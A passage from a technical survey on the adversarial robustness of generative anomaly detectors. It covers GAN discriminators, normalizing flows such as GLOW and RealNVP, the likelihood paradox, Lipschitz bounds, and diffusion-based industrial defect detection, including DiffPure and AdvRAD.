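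The defence in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also outperformed ATD when CIFAR-100 was the normal data, with an average AUROC of 0.875.

### Perturbations aimed at a classifier

A discriminator could also detect adversarial attacks on a separate classifier. Here the perturbation is the anomaly, and the attacker may not know that a detector exists. In *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks*, first released in 2021, Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2022) report that an ordinary discriminator often fails to detect such perturbations, and that they barely change the reconstruction error.

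In this failure, the detector's score doesn't react to a change made for another purpose, whereas the attacks on OpenGAN and ATD described above change the score deliberately. Ignoring small perturbations is desirable in a detector of cracks or tumours, but it makes a detector of attacks miss what it is meant to find.

This claim has little direct evidence behind it, because the only ordinary GAN detector in the comparison is f-AnoGAN, whose anomaly score depends only partly on the discriminator. Wang and colleagues measured the area under the ROC curve up to a false alarm rate of 0.2, so a perfect detector scores 0.2 and guessing scores 0.02. Against three kinds of attack, f-AnoGAN scored between 0.089 and 0.100 on MNIST and about 0.057 on CIFAR-10, which is better than guessing but too low to be useful.

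Their alternative is a GAN whose discriminator also estimates the class of an image. For an image x that the attacked classifier assigns to class ĉ, the detector computes

log D(x) + log p_D(ĉ | x),

where p_D is the discriminator's own class probability, and raises an alarm if the sum is low. If a perturbation makes the classifier label a cat as a dog, the discriminator may still recognise a cat and give "dog" a low probability. This score reached between 0.182 and 0.190 on CIFAR-10. Much of the success probably comes from comparing the opinions of two networks, since the reconstruction error of the same class-conditional GAN did little better than guessing.

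The comparison works only if the attacker ignores the discriminator. Wang and colleagues also ran a white-box attack on the classifier and discriminator together, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. This attack needed larger perturbations and more steps than an attack on the classifier alone, but it fooled both networks on every image when the perturbation size was unlimited.

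## Normalizing flows that score inputs by likelihood

A normalizing flow learns a density from normal data alone, without a discriminator or a generator to compete with it. Its usual anomaly score is the negative logarithm of that density, which follows from the change-of-variables formula given earlier:

A(x) = −log p_Z(f(x)) − log |det J(x)|.

Reconstruction error would be useless here. Because f is invertible, a flow reproduces every input exactly, including every anomaly.

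Most experiments on attacks and failures use two flows for images, RealNVP and GLOW. Both consist mainly of affine coupling layers. Such a layer splits its input into two halves, u and v. It leaves v unchanged and passes a copy to neural networks that output a log-scale s(v) and a shift t(v). The other half becomes

u′ = exp(s(v)) · u + t(v).

Since v is still available afterwards, the inverse pass can recompute s(v) and t(v) and undo the step. The layer adds the sum of the values in s(v) to log |det J|. Between these layers, GLOW also mixes the colour channels with learned matrices.

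Training maximises log p(x) on normal data, which rewards a large determinant and therefore a map that spreads neighbouring inputs apart. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) point out that this encourages greater sensitivity to changes in the input, whereas many regularisation methods penalise it. A linear flow shows where the sensitivity is greatest.

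### The optimal attack on a Gaussian model

If f is linear and the latent density is Gaussian, the density of the inputs is also Gaussian, with a mean μ and a covariance matrix K. Pope, Balaji and Feizi (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models*, derived the best possible attack on this model. Apart from a constant, the score is

A(x) = ½ (x − μ)ᵀ K⁻¹ (x − μ).

The attacker wants to cause a false alarm and looks for the perturbation δ, with a Euclidean length of at most ε, that raises the score most. The derivation has four steps:

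1. Add a multiplier η for the limit on length and set the derivative with respect to δ to zero. This gives (K⁻¹ − 2ηI)δ = K⁻¹(μ − x).
2. Write K = UΛUᵀ. The columns of U are the directions in which the data vary independently, and λᵢ is the variance along direction i. Let c = Uᵀ(μ − x), so that cᵢ is the displacement from x back to the mean along direction i. (The theorem in the paper misprints this definition, but the proof in the appendix has it right.)
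3. The equation now separates into one equation per direction, with the solution δᵢ = cᵢ / (1 − 2ηλᵢ).
4. Choose η so that δ uses the whole budget, Σ cᵢ² / (1 − 2ηλᵢ)² = ε², and so that 2ηλᵢ ≥ 1 for every i. The second condition picks out the maximum.

Under that condition the denominators are negative, so δ points away from the mean. The smallest variance gives the denominator closest to zero, so most of the budget tends to go to the direction in which normal data vary least. For an input exactly at the mean, the entire budget goes to that direction.

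In a two-dimensional Gaussian model with a variance of 1 along one axis and 0.01 along the other, a perturbation of length 0.3 from the mean along the first axis lowers the log-likelihood by 0.3² / (2 × 1) = 0.045. A perturbation of the same length along the second axis lowers it by 0.3² / (2 × 0.01) = 4.5, a hundred times as much.

The formula matters more away from the mean. For an input one standard deviation out in both directions, at (1, 0.1), the optimal perturbation is about (0.008, 0.300), almost entirely along the narrow direction. It lowers the log-likelihood by 7.5, while moving the same distance straight away from the mean would lower it by only 0.7.

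If the data is narrow in some direction, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the flow has to stretch that direction tenfold to match the unit variance of the latent Gaussian. A change of 0.3 in the input then becomes a change of 3 in the latent point. The flow needs this stretching to fit the data well, so even perfect training would not remove the weakness. In photographs, neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so the difference between them is a narrow direction, and a faint grainy pattern changes many of these differences at once.

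Anomalies that deviate in a direction where normal data vary little are easy to detect but also easy to disguise, as the same model illustrates. An input at (0, 0.5) is five standard deviations out along the narrow direction and has a score of 12.5. A perturbation of length 0.3 moves it to (0, 0.2) and lowers its score to 2. An input at (5, 0) also scores 12.5, but the best perturbation of the same length lowers its score only to 11.0.

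### GLOW and RealNVP under attack

There is no such formula for deep flows, so Pope and colleagues used PGD on the log-likelihood, limiting the change to each pixel value. They report the negative log-likelihood in bits per dimension, the total in bits divided by the number of values in the image. A model that considered all 256 brightness levels equally likely would give every image exactly 8 bits per dimension, so a result above 8 is worse than that of a model that has learned nothing.

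The next table shows the averages for GLOW on CIFAR-10 and on LSUN Bedroom, a collection of bedroom photographs. The budget is in brightness steps out of 255.

| Budget | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | Adversarial | Hybrid | LSUN, ordinary training | Adversarial | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 14 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
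| 4 | 320 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 15.2 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 2.0 million | 5.8 | 5.9 | 27.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |

With ordinary training, a change of two brightness steps raised the average negative log-likelihood on CIFAR-10 from 3.4 to 14 bits per value. Each image has 3,072 values, so its log-likelihood fell by more than 32,000 bits on average.

The figure of 2.0 million is much less certain. Pope and colleagues found that GLOW's results on CIFAR-10 varied between evaluations at budgets of 8 and above, with values as high as 10¹⁶, but hardly varied at lower budgets. Their example image, a frog, went from 1.6 to 150 at a budget of 8. The average may therefore depend on a few images with enormous values.

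Coupling layers can produce such extremes because the scale exp(s(v)) depends on the input and multiplies it. *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks* (2020) gives a bound on how much an affine coupling layer can stretch distances, but only for inputs within a bounded range. Stacking dozens of layers can compound the effect. If the latent term alone accounted for 2.0 million bits per dimension, a typical latent value would be about 1,700 standard deviations from zero. The input-dependent scaling doesn't explain why the bedroom model's average instead levelled off near 36, even at a budget of 32.

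RealNVP was also vulnerable. Pope and colleagues attacked it with a budget of 8 and compared the attack with uniform random noise of the same maximum size.

| Change to the image | CelebA | LSUN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Uniform noise | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 14.3 | 10.9 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 17.9 | 14.4 |
| PGD, 50 steps | 24.9 | 19.8 |

The noise alone roughly doubled the average on CelebA. This fits the Gaussian model, in which noise has some component along every narrow direction. PGD with 50 steps raised the average more than seven times as much as noise did, so most of its effect came from following the gradient. The results were still getting worse between 20 and 50 steps, so a longer attack would probably have done more damage.

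Pope and colleagues also ran the attack in reverse, to make an anomaly look normal to the model. They started from images of random values between 0 and 255 and used 100 PGD steps to raise the likelihood. With a budget of 8, one such image reached 4.2 bits per dimension on the CIFAR-10 model, not far above the average of 3.4 for real photographs, though a person would still see only noise.

The Gaussian model doesn't predict this. The noise has a standard deviation of about 74 brightness steps, so a perturbation of 8 steps per value is large enough to cancel it in only about 1% of directions, and the image would remain far from normal in the rest. GLOW's response probably comes from its nonlinear layers, which can create small regions of high density far from any training data.

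Pope and colleagues reported only likelihoods. They did not measure detection AUROC or test a threshold, so their results don't show how many anomalies a flow-based detector would miss. False alarms are easier to predict, because a threshold that accepts most clean photographs, at around 3.4 bits, would almost certainly reject images at 14 bits. The evidence that attacks can hide anomalies is weaker, because it consists of examples made from pure noise, which looks nothing like a cracked part or a tumour, and the paper gives no average likelihood for them.

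### Training on attacked images

The middle columns of the GLOW table show two defences. One is adversarial training, in which GLOW learned only from images attacked in 10 steps with a budget of 8. Its average at that budget fell from 2.0 million to 5.8 on CIFAR-10, but its average on clean images rose from 3.4 to 4.7. The model had learned the distribution of attacked images instead of clean ones. When Pope and colleagues generated new images from it, an ordinary GLOW assigned them low likelihoods, much as it did to attacked photographs.

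Hybrid adversarial training mixes clean and attacked images in equal numbers in every batch. It was almost as robust, with an average of 5.9 under the same attack, and it worsened results on clean images much less, from 3.4 to 3.6 on CIFAR-10 and from 2.4 to 2.9 on the bedrooms. Pope and colleagues call this the best of both worlds, which is fair for a density model. But a detector also has to give anomalies higher scores than normal images, and the study didn't test whether the retrained models do.

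Their own analysis of a simple case shows why this matters. Suppose the data have the same variance σ² in every direction. The best attack then moves each input straight away from the mean. Retraining on the attacked data keeps the mean and multiplies the variance by 1 + α, where, for σ = 1 and n dimensions,

α = (2ε · E‖x − μ‖ + ε²) / n.

With 100 dimensions and ε = 1, α is about 0.21. The attack lowers the log-likelihood by 10.5 on average before retraining and by 8.7 after one round. If the variance grows by the same factor in every round, the attack lowers it by 1.6 after ten rounds. Retraining also lowers the log-likelihood of clean data, by 0.8 after one round and by 53 after ten. Pope and colleagues prove that, with high probability, enough rounds of retraining make the effect of an attack as small as desired.

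However, the variance keeps growing only if each round perturbs data that earlier rounds have already perturbed, with a budget that grows with the data's spread. Ordinary adversarial training starts from the clean data every time, so in this model it would multiply the variance by 1 + α only once.

More importantly, this kind of robustness doesn't help detection. In the equal-variance model, the score depends only on an input's distance from the mean. Raising the variance divides every squared distance by the same number, so all inputs, attacked or not, keep their order and the AUROC doesn't change. Retraining can improve detection only if it changes the shape of the density, for example by widening the narrow directions more than the others.

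Pope and colleagues also considered a universal perturbation, a single δ that the attacker adds to every input. Averaged over normal data, the terms that depend on the individual input cancel, and the increase in the score is

½ δᵀK⁻¹δ.

The attacker's best choice is again the narrowest direction, which gives an average increase of ε² / (2λ), where λ is the smallest variance. Adversarial training provably fails against this universal perturbation, because retraining on the shifted data moves the model's mean by δ but leaves its covariance unchanged. The retrained model is as sensitive as before, so another shift of the same size does the same damage to data that match the retrained model.

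In the earlier example, with a variance of 0.01 and a shift of 0.3, the attack raises the score by 4.5 on average. After retraining, clean inputs are 0.3 away from the new mean, so their average score rises by 4.5 without any attack. If an attacker reverses the sign of the perturbation, the inputs move 0.6 away from the new mean and the average increase becomes 18.

But the proof assumes that retraining always uses perturbations with the same sign. The perturbations δ and −δ are equally effective, and a developer could choose between them at random for each training input. The mean would then stay the same, the variance in the narrow direction would rise from 0.01 to 0.10, and the same attack would raise the score by only 0.45. The negative result applies to one simple procedure and doesn't rule out other forms of adversarial training.

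### Unfamiliar data with a high likelihood

Flows can also fail without an attack. Nalisnick and colleagues trained GLOW on CIFAR-10 and found that it assigned higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own test images. The house numbers averaged 2.389 bits per dimension and the test images 3.464, where fewer bits mean higher likelihood. Similarly, a model trained on Fashion-MNIST averaged 1.833 on handwritten digits and 2.958 on clothing. The result held for a VAE and for PixelCNN, a model that predicts an image one pixel at a time. Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, independently found the same failure and described such datasets as "not even adversarial by construction".

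Unlike an attack, which alters one input at a time, this failure gives whole datasets of unaltered images the wrong rank. An attacker would not need to alter an image of a house number to get it past this detector. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, cite an AUROC of 0.064 for GLOW on this pair of datasets, so a further drop under attack would add little information.

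Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the failure to differences in variance. Images of house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images but vary less around them, so they lie inside the region that CIFAR-10 covers. To test this explanation, the researchers reduced the contrast of images by moving pixel values towards mid-grey, and the likelihood rose. A constant image had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension. An attacker can therefore lower an image's anomaly score without any gradient by reducing its contrast, although the change may be visible.

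Their explanation also applies to a model that fits perfectly, as a calculation with entropy shows. Let P be the distribution of normal data, Q that of the anomalies and p the model's density. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) splits the difference between their average log-likelihoods into

E_P[log p] − E_Q[log p] = KL(Q‖p) − KL(P‖p) + H(Q) − H(P).

KL measures how badly the model fits each distribution, and the entropy H measures how spread out a distribution is. For a good model, KL(P‖p) is close to zero and KL(Q‖p) is positive, which favours normal data. But if the anomalies are much simpler than normal data, H(Q) − H(P) is strongly negative and can outweigh this advantage.

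Suppose normal data and anomalies are one-dimensional Gaussians with mean 0, and their variances are 1 and 0.25 respectively. A perfect model has KL(P‖p) = 0 and KL(Q‖p) ≈ 0.318, and the entropy of the anomalies minus that of the normal data is about −0.693. The average log-likelihood of normal data minus that of anomalies is therefore about −0.375, so the model assigns anomalies a higher log-likelihood on average. With 3,072 such independent dimensions, the gap would be about 1,152, and almost every anomaly would have a higher likelihood than almost every normal input.

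Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, changed the entropy directly by adding Gaussian noise to the house numbers. On a GLOW trained on CIFAR-10, noise with a standard deviation of about 0.01 raised the AUROC from below 0.1 to nearly 1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is between two and three brightness steps. The noise did not make the house numbers easier for a person to recognise, so the flow's ranking depended much more on faint texture, which a small perturbation can also change, than on what the images showed.

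Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) found in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* that flows learn correlations between nearby pixels, along with general transformations that are not specific to the training images. They improved detection by changing the design of the coupling layers.

Other remedies change the score. Choi and colleagues trained five models and subtracted the variance of their log-likelihoods from the mean, which penalises inputs on which the models disagree. This score correctly identified house numbers as anomalies. A typicality test flags inputs whose likelihood is unusually high or low. In a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples are about √3072 ≈ 55 units away from it, so the test would flag an input near the centre. However, PGD can raise or lower a likelihood, so an attacker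 could aim for the average likelihood of normal data instead of the highest possible value.

Kim and Yoon's own method adds noise to every test image, and adds more if the image's features, taken from a pretrained network, are unlike those of stored normal images. It performed about as well when the flow received the noise without the image, so the feature comparison must provide most of the useful information, and an attacker would probably target it. Khan and Krawczyk's attack, described earlier, reversed the ranking of a detector that relied on a similar comparison.

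Likelihood works much better on data with fewer dimensions. Kim and colleagues tested a simple flow on 47 tabular datasets, most with fewer than 100 features, and compared it with 13 other detectors. The flow had the highest mean AUROC, 0.858, and the next best had 0.836. They counted a result as a likelihood failure only if most other detectors did better by a clear margin, and they found such failures to be rare. The flow's AUROC was below 0.5 on one dataset, on yeast proteins, but so were the scores of most of the other detectors.

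The flow also did well on image features from a pretrained network, with an AUROC of 0.953 on CIFAR-10 and 0.910 on the industrial photographs of MVTec-AD. CFlow and FastFlow, which detect industrial defects, also apply flows to image features. These results are for clean data, and a feature extractor gives the attacker another network to exploit.

### Why a perfect density is not enough

The entropy argument shows that a perfect density can rank anomalies above normal data. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, go further and argue that density alone cannot determine which inputs are anomalous, because density depends on how we represent the inputs.

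Suppose a factory makes square tiles and records the length s of each side. The density of lengths is 0.3 at s = 1 and 0.4 at s = 2, so the smaller tile looks more anomalous. Another factory records the area, s², of the same tiles. By the change-of-variables formula, the density of areas is the density of lengths divided by 2s. This gives 0.3 / 2 = 0.15 for the smaller tile and 0.4 / 4 = 0.10 for the larger one, so the larger tile now looks more anomalous, even though both densities are correct and both records contain the same information.

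Le Lan and Dinh prove two general versions of this result:

- For almost any ranking of the inputs, there is an invertible change of description under which the true density produces that ranking. Stretching or squeezing a single coordinate by the right amount at each point is enough.
- In two or more dimensions, the change can even leave the overall distribution as it was, for example a standard Gaussian, while swapping the densities of one normal input and one anomaly. Knowing that the latent points follow a Gaussian therefore doesn't guarantee that anomalies are in its outer regions.

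Their pixel example needs no unusual change of description. Nearly all pixels in an image are shades of black, and about one in a thousand is white. The blacks cover a thousand times more volume in colour space than the whites, so the two groups have equal density. A perfect density model therefore gives the white pixels the same likelihood as the black ones and treats both as normal. It flags only a few pixels of one dark shade of grey, which a person would hardly notice.

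This argument rests on the principle that a detector with unlimited data should give the same answer under any invertible description of the data. Le Lan and Dinh answer the objection that pixels or sensor readings are natural descriptions, and that designers have no reason to consider others, by arguing that the description already depends on camera settings and image processing, which are usually chosen without regard to anomaly detection. A competing explanation blames the failures on errors in the learned density and assumes that normal data and anomalies never overlap. Le Lan and Dinh doubt this assumption because even slight Gaussian noise makes every image possible under both distributions.

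A detector can avoid depending on how the data is described by dividing the density of normal data by a background density that represents possible anomalies. Changing the description multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. However, the designer has to specify what anomalies might look like. The ratio is also still vulnerable to ordinary attacks, because its independence from the description doesn't limit how much it can change when the input itself changes.

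Le Lan and Dinh warn that a malicious person could use their construction to manipulate a detector without altering the model. The attacker would need to control how the system represents its inputs. A PGD attacker needs to control only the input, and exploits how steeply the learned density changes around it. Correcting the learned density wouldn't remove the problem that Le Lan and Dinh describe, and a better representation wouldn't necessarily make the density less steep.

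### The guarantee for one-step flow matching

*Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* offers a mathematical limit on how far an attack can move the score. Its detector, TCCM, is for tabular data and had the best average rank among 45 detectors on 47 datasets. Despite the name, flow matching doesn't require an invertible map here, and the score isn't a likelihood. TCCM trains a network v to output the vector that leads from a normal input x to the origin, which is −x. The score is the length of the error:

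A(x) = ‖v(x) + x‖.

The network also receives a time value, which stays fixed during detection. For a familiar input, v(x) is close to −x and the score is close to zero.

The guarantee assumes that v has a finite Lipschitz constant L. A perturbation δ then changes v(x) by at most L‖δ‖ and x by exactly ‖δ‖. By the triangle inequality,

|A(x + δ) − A(x)| ≤ (L + 1) · ‖δ‖.

If an input's score is more than (L + 1)ε from the threshold, no perturbation with a Euclidean length of up to ε can change the detector's decision, no matter which attack produces it.

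TCCM's network satisfies the assumption of a finite L because it consists of a few linear layers with simple activation functions between them. Most neural networks also have a finite L, so the assumption alone doesn't guarantee much robustness. The paper's main text mentions spectral normalization and other ways to control L as options, but it gives no value for L and doesn't test the detector under attack. If L were 9 and an attacker changed each of 100 features by 0.1 standard deviations, the perturbation would have a length of 1 and the score could change by up to 10. Whether that matters depends on how far apart the scores of normal inputs and anomalies are.

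The result doesn't depend on flow matching. The encoder-based GAN detectors discussed earlier have a bound of the same form, and a perfect latent search has a stronger bound with no unknown constant.

A small L also limits detection, because an anomaly at distance d from a normal input can score at most (L + 1)d higher than that input. If small attacks can barely change the score, subtle anomalies can score only slightly higher than nearby normal inputs.

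Even a known Lipschitz constant would need careful interpretation. The Gaussian detector has one if it reports the square root of (x − μ)ᵀK⁻¹(x − μ), which leaves the ranking of inputs unchanged. If the smallest variance is 0.01, the constant is 10, and a perturbation of length 0.3 can raise the score of an input at the mean from 0 to 3, the score of an input three standard deviations away.

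## Industrial defect detectors and the diffusion model proposed as a defence

Pope and colleagues measured how an attack changes a flow's likelihoods, but not how many anomalies a flow-based detector would then miss. Cao and colleagues measured the effect on detection by attacking two flow-based detectors of manufacturing defects and three detectors of other designs. They then built a detector from a diffusion model to resist the same attack.

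The researchers' main dataset was MVTec AD, which covers 15 categories of textures and objects, such as leather, screws and toothbrushes, and more than 70 types of defect. They also used VisA, with 12 kinds of object, and BTAD, with three industrial products. They resized all images to 256 by 256 pixels and ran a two-sided PGD attack with a budget of 2/255, a quarter of the budget in many of the earlier experiments on colour photographs.

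### Five detectors under the same attack

OCR-GAN is an autoencoder with GAN training. Its anomaly score combines the reconstruction error with the difference between the discriminator's features for the input and for its reconstruction.

The other four detectors first pass the image through a network pretrained on ordinary photographs to get a list of features for each part of the image. CFlow and FastFlow train a normalizing flow on the features of normal products and give a high score to features with a low likelihood. SPADE instead stores the features of normal images and scores a new image by the distance to the nearest stored ones, at several scales. CFA also measures distances to stored features, but first trains a small network that pulls normal features into tight clusters.

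OCR-GAN, CFlow and FastFlow are therefore generative detectors, and SPADE and CFA are not. The table gives the average AUROC on MVTec AD.

| Detector | Generative model | Clean | ℓ∞ attack, 2/255 | ℓ2 attack, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCR-GAN | GAN | 0.878 | 0.000 | 0.037 |
| CFlow | Normalizing flow | 0.960 | 0.000 | 0.103 |
| FastFlow | Normalizing flow | 0.985 | 0.023 | 0.099 |
| SPADE | None | 0.854 | 0.000 | 0.076 |
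| CFA | None | 0.992 | 0.002 | 0.439 |

(The category results for FastFlow actually average 0.964 and 0.027, so the paper probably contains a misprint.)

Under the ℓ∞ attack, all five detectors ranked almost every normal product as more anomalous than almost every defective one. The results on VisA were similar. On BTAD, FastFlow had an AUROC of 0.117 and CFA had 0.152, which are still close to a complete reversal of the correct ranking.

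SPADE and CFA failed as badly as the generative detectors, so these results give no reason to blame generative modelling. They also don't show that all five detectors share one weakness, because Cao and colleagues made separate perturbations for each detector and didn't test transfer. The pretrained network is a plausible common cause of four of the failures, but not of OCR-GAN's.

Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues (2025), in *PatchGuard*, tried to remove that cause from PatchCore, a nearest-neighbour detector similar to SPADE, by replacing its ordinary feature network with an adversarially trained one. Under 1,000 PGD steps at 8/255, its AUROC on MVTec AD rose from 0.039 to 0.143, while its clean AUROC fell from 0.991 to 0.923. Ordinary features therefore accounted for only a small part of PatchCore's vulnerability at this budget.

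The ℓ2 budget of 0.2 is much tighter than a change of 2/255 to each of an image's 196,608 colour values, which would have a Euclidean length of about 3.48. Even with this smaller budget, four of the five detectors fell to about 0.10 or below. CFA still scored 0.439, but SPADE, which also relies on distances to stored features, scored only 0.076, so whether a detector uses a generative model doesn't explain the difference.

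SPADE's collapse also shows that PGD can work directly on some nearest-neighbour detectors, although Khan and Krawczyk needed a substitute network to attack theirs.

### Why purifying the image first fails

Like Defense-GAN, DiffPure purifies images for a classifier, but it uses a diffusion model. Weili Nie and colleagues introduced it in 2022. DiffPure adds Gaussian noise to the attacked image, which masks the small perturbation. The diffusion model then removes the noise and fills in the lost detail using what it has learned about clean images. The purified image should still show the same subject as the original.

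Purification removes some of the detail that a defect detector needs. A diffusion model trained on normal products can remove a scratch as well as an adversarial perturbation, because neither is part of the normal appearance it learned. In an example by Cao and colleagues, DiffPure erased a patch of discolouration on leather together with the perturbation. The detector then received an image of flawless leather and gave it a low anomaly score.

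The table shows the average AUROC on MVTec AD for DiffPure combined with CFA at different noise levels, measured in diffusion steps out of a maximum of 1,000.

| Diffusion steps in DiffPure | Clean | Both attacked, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None (CFA alone) | 0.992 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 0.932 | 0.227 |
| 25 | 0.896 | 0.424 |
| 50 | 0.853 | 0.503 |
| 100 | 0.787 | 0.532 |
| 200 | 0.683 | 0.500 |
| 300 | 0.630 | 0.496 |

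A few diffusion steps leave most defects intact, along with much of the perturbation. With 300 steps, the detector does little better than guessing even on clean images. The best AUROC under attack, 0.532, is also close to guessing, and the setting that achieves it lowers the clean AUROC by a fifth.

The trade-off was less severe for some products. With 100 steps, CFA's AUROC on bottles was still 0.985 on clean images and 0.956 under attack, perhaps because bottle defects are large enough to remain visible through the noise. On toothbrushes, the figures were 0.747 and 0.342. An operator would have to tune the noise to each product, and for many products no setting works well. On VisA, the average under attack never exceeded 0.400.

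Later work on DiffPure suggests that purification may be weaker still. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) re-examined its results for a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs. The original evaluation used the adjoint method, which estimates the gradient of a long denoising process by numerically solving a further equation, and its attack left 74.4% of the images correctly classified. Lee and Kim shortened the denoising process and computed its gradient directly, which lowered the figure to 46.8%. A poor gradient estimate would make DiffPure combined with CFA look more robust than it is, so this error can't explain the poor results in the table.

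### How AdvRAD scores an image

Cao and colleagues avoided the trade-off by using the diffusion model as the detector. Their method, AdvRAD, also removes defects and perturbations together, but then compares the result with the original input, so removing a defect raises the anomaly score instead of hiding the defect.

AdvRAD works as follows:

1. It mixes the input x with random Gaussian noise η in one step: xₖ = √ᾱₖ · x + √(1 − ᾱₖ) · η. Here ᾱₖ is the product of 1 − β over the first k diffusion steps, with k = 100.
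2. A network trained on normal products looks at xₖ and predicts the noise. Call the prediction η̂.
3. The detector subtracts the predicted noise and rescales the image: x̂ = (xₖ − √(1 − ᾱₖ) · η̂) / √ᾱₖ.
4. It computes the squared difference between x and x̂ at four resolutions, from full size to one eighth, then averages and smooths the four error maps.
5. It subtracts the average error map of normal training images. The score is the largest absolute deviation at any pixel.

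Step 3 replaces the usual gradual denoising with a single pass. This cut the computing time for a toothbrush image from 46 seconds to half a second and raised the clean AUROC on screws from 0.964 to 0.993.

With the standard linear noise schedule, the mixture at k = 100 keeps about 95% of the image's contrast and contains noise with a standard deviation of 0.32. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, as they usually do in diffusion models, that standard deviation is about 41 brightness steps, whereas the attacker can change a pixel value by at most two.

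Suppose a stained pixel has a brightness of 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, and AdvRAD reproduces it as unstained leather with a brightness of 0.58. The squared error is 0.28² ≈ 0.078. The attacker can brighten the pixel by about 0.008, so if the reproduction stays the same, the error falls only to 0.074. A successful attack therefore has to make the network reproduce part of the stain. The bound for a perfect latent search uses the same idea.

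Substituting the first formula into the second shows what the attacker has to control:

x̂ − x = √((1 − ᾱₖ) / ᾱₖ) · (η − η̂).

The difference between the input and its reproduction is the network's error in predicting the noise, multiplied by a factor of about 0.34 at k = 100. To hide a defect, the attacker has to make the network predict the noise around it more accurately, whereas a large error in one place is enough to cause a false alarm, because the score is a maximum over pixels.

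On MVTec AD, AdvRAD's average AUROC was 0.939 on clean images and 0.811 under the ℓ∞ attack. The corresponding figures were 0.963 and 0.813 on VisA, and 0.932 and 0.878 on BTAD. Cao and colleagues describe its clean performance on MVTec AD as on par with the best methods, although CFA's AUROC of 0.992 is clearly higher.

The averages also hide some failures. The attack barely affected AdvRAD on grids, where the AUROC fell from 1.000 to 0.996, but the AUROC fell from 0.944 to 0.390 on pills and from 0.792 to 0.389 on cables. On those two products, the attack still made AdvRAD rank most pairs of normal and defective images in the wrong order.

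AdvRAD nevertheless did much better than the other defences in the study. Adversarial training of CFA on normal images gave an AUROC of only 0.264 under attack on BTAD, and the same training of FastFlow gave 0.049. The study also retested two defences for autoencoders on MVTec AD:

| Detector | Clean | ℓ∞ attack, 2/255 | ℓ2 attack, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrincipaLS | 0.464 | 0.160 | 0.408 |
| APAE | 0.647 | 0.299 | 0.612 |
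| AdvRAD | 0.939 | 0.811 | 0.888 |

PrincipaLS, which compresses the latent code to a few numbers, was worse than guessing before any attack, so its further fall is weak evidence of whether the compression removes perturbations. Its clean result also depends on the implementation, since Nafez and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.638 on the same dataset. Under a stronger attack at 8/255, their figure fell to 0.106. Both retests suggest that the gains on handwritten digits don't carry over to industrial photographs.

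### Does diffusion itself provide the protection?

AnoDDPM, another diffusion-based detector in the study, was far less robust. Julian Wyatt and colleagues designed it to find tumours in medical scans. It also adds noise to an image and removes it, but it uses simplex noise, which varies smoothly across the image, instead of Gaussian noise, which is independent at every pixel. Cao and colleagues gave AnoDDPM the same single-step denoising as AdvRAD and compared two ways of scoring the result on MVTec AD.

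| Detector | Noise | Score | Clean | Both attacked, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnoDDPM | Simplex | Largest squared pixel error | 0.832 | 0.353 |
| AnoDDPM | Simplex | AdvRAD's score | 0.840 | 0.231 |
| AdvRAD | Gaussian | AdvRAD's score | 0.939 | 0.811 |

Using a diffusion model is therefore not enough to make a detector robust. AdvRAD's score doesn't explain its robustness either, since using that score made AnoDDPM easier to attack. Cao and colleagues attribute AnoDDPM's weakness to its simplex noise. This noise is smooth, so it probably leaves much of a fine-grained perturbation uncovered, and the network can still react to the perturbation. But the two detectors also needed separately trained networks, and other differences between these networks could have contributed.

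The amount of noise matters as well as its type. On four categories of MVTec AD, AdvRAD's AUROC under attack averaged 0.917 with 50 diffusion steps, 0.969 with 100 and 0.973 with 200. It fell to 0.968 with 300 steps, as performance on clean images also declined. In another test, replacing the linear noise schedule with a cosine one lowered the average under attack from 0.921 to 0.884. The cosine schedule has added about half as much noise by step 100, which could explain the drop.

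Adding noise only during training doesn't help. Cao and colleagues trained FastFlow and CFA on images with added Gaussian noise, but their AUROCs under attack were still only about 0.005 and 0.027. AdvRAD also adds noise to every image it tests, which heavily obscures the attacker's changes before they reach the network.

Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, offer a geometrical explanation of this effect for purified classifiers. When they purified a cluster of slightly different versions of a CIFAR-10 photograph with the same noise, the cluster shrank to about a quarter of its original radius. More diffusion steps compressed the cluster further and made the classifier more robust. When the attacker knew the noise, the share of images classified correctly under attack rose from 0.1% after 10 steps to 35.3% after 150.

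If AdvRAD compresses perturbations similarly, its reproduction would barely change when the attacker changes the input, as in the stained leather example. However, Liu and Wei measured an average over random perturbations, while an attacker looks for the direction that the model compresses least.

They also found that purification moves attacked images further from the clean originals, contrary to the common explanation that it moves them back towards the originals. The average distance grew from 1.08 to 3.64 because the model replaced fine detail with new detail of its own.

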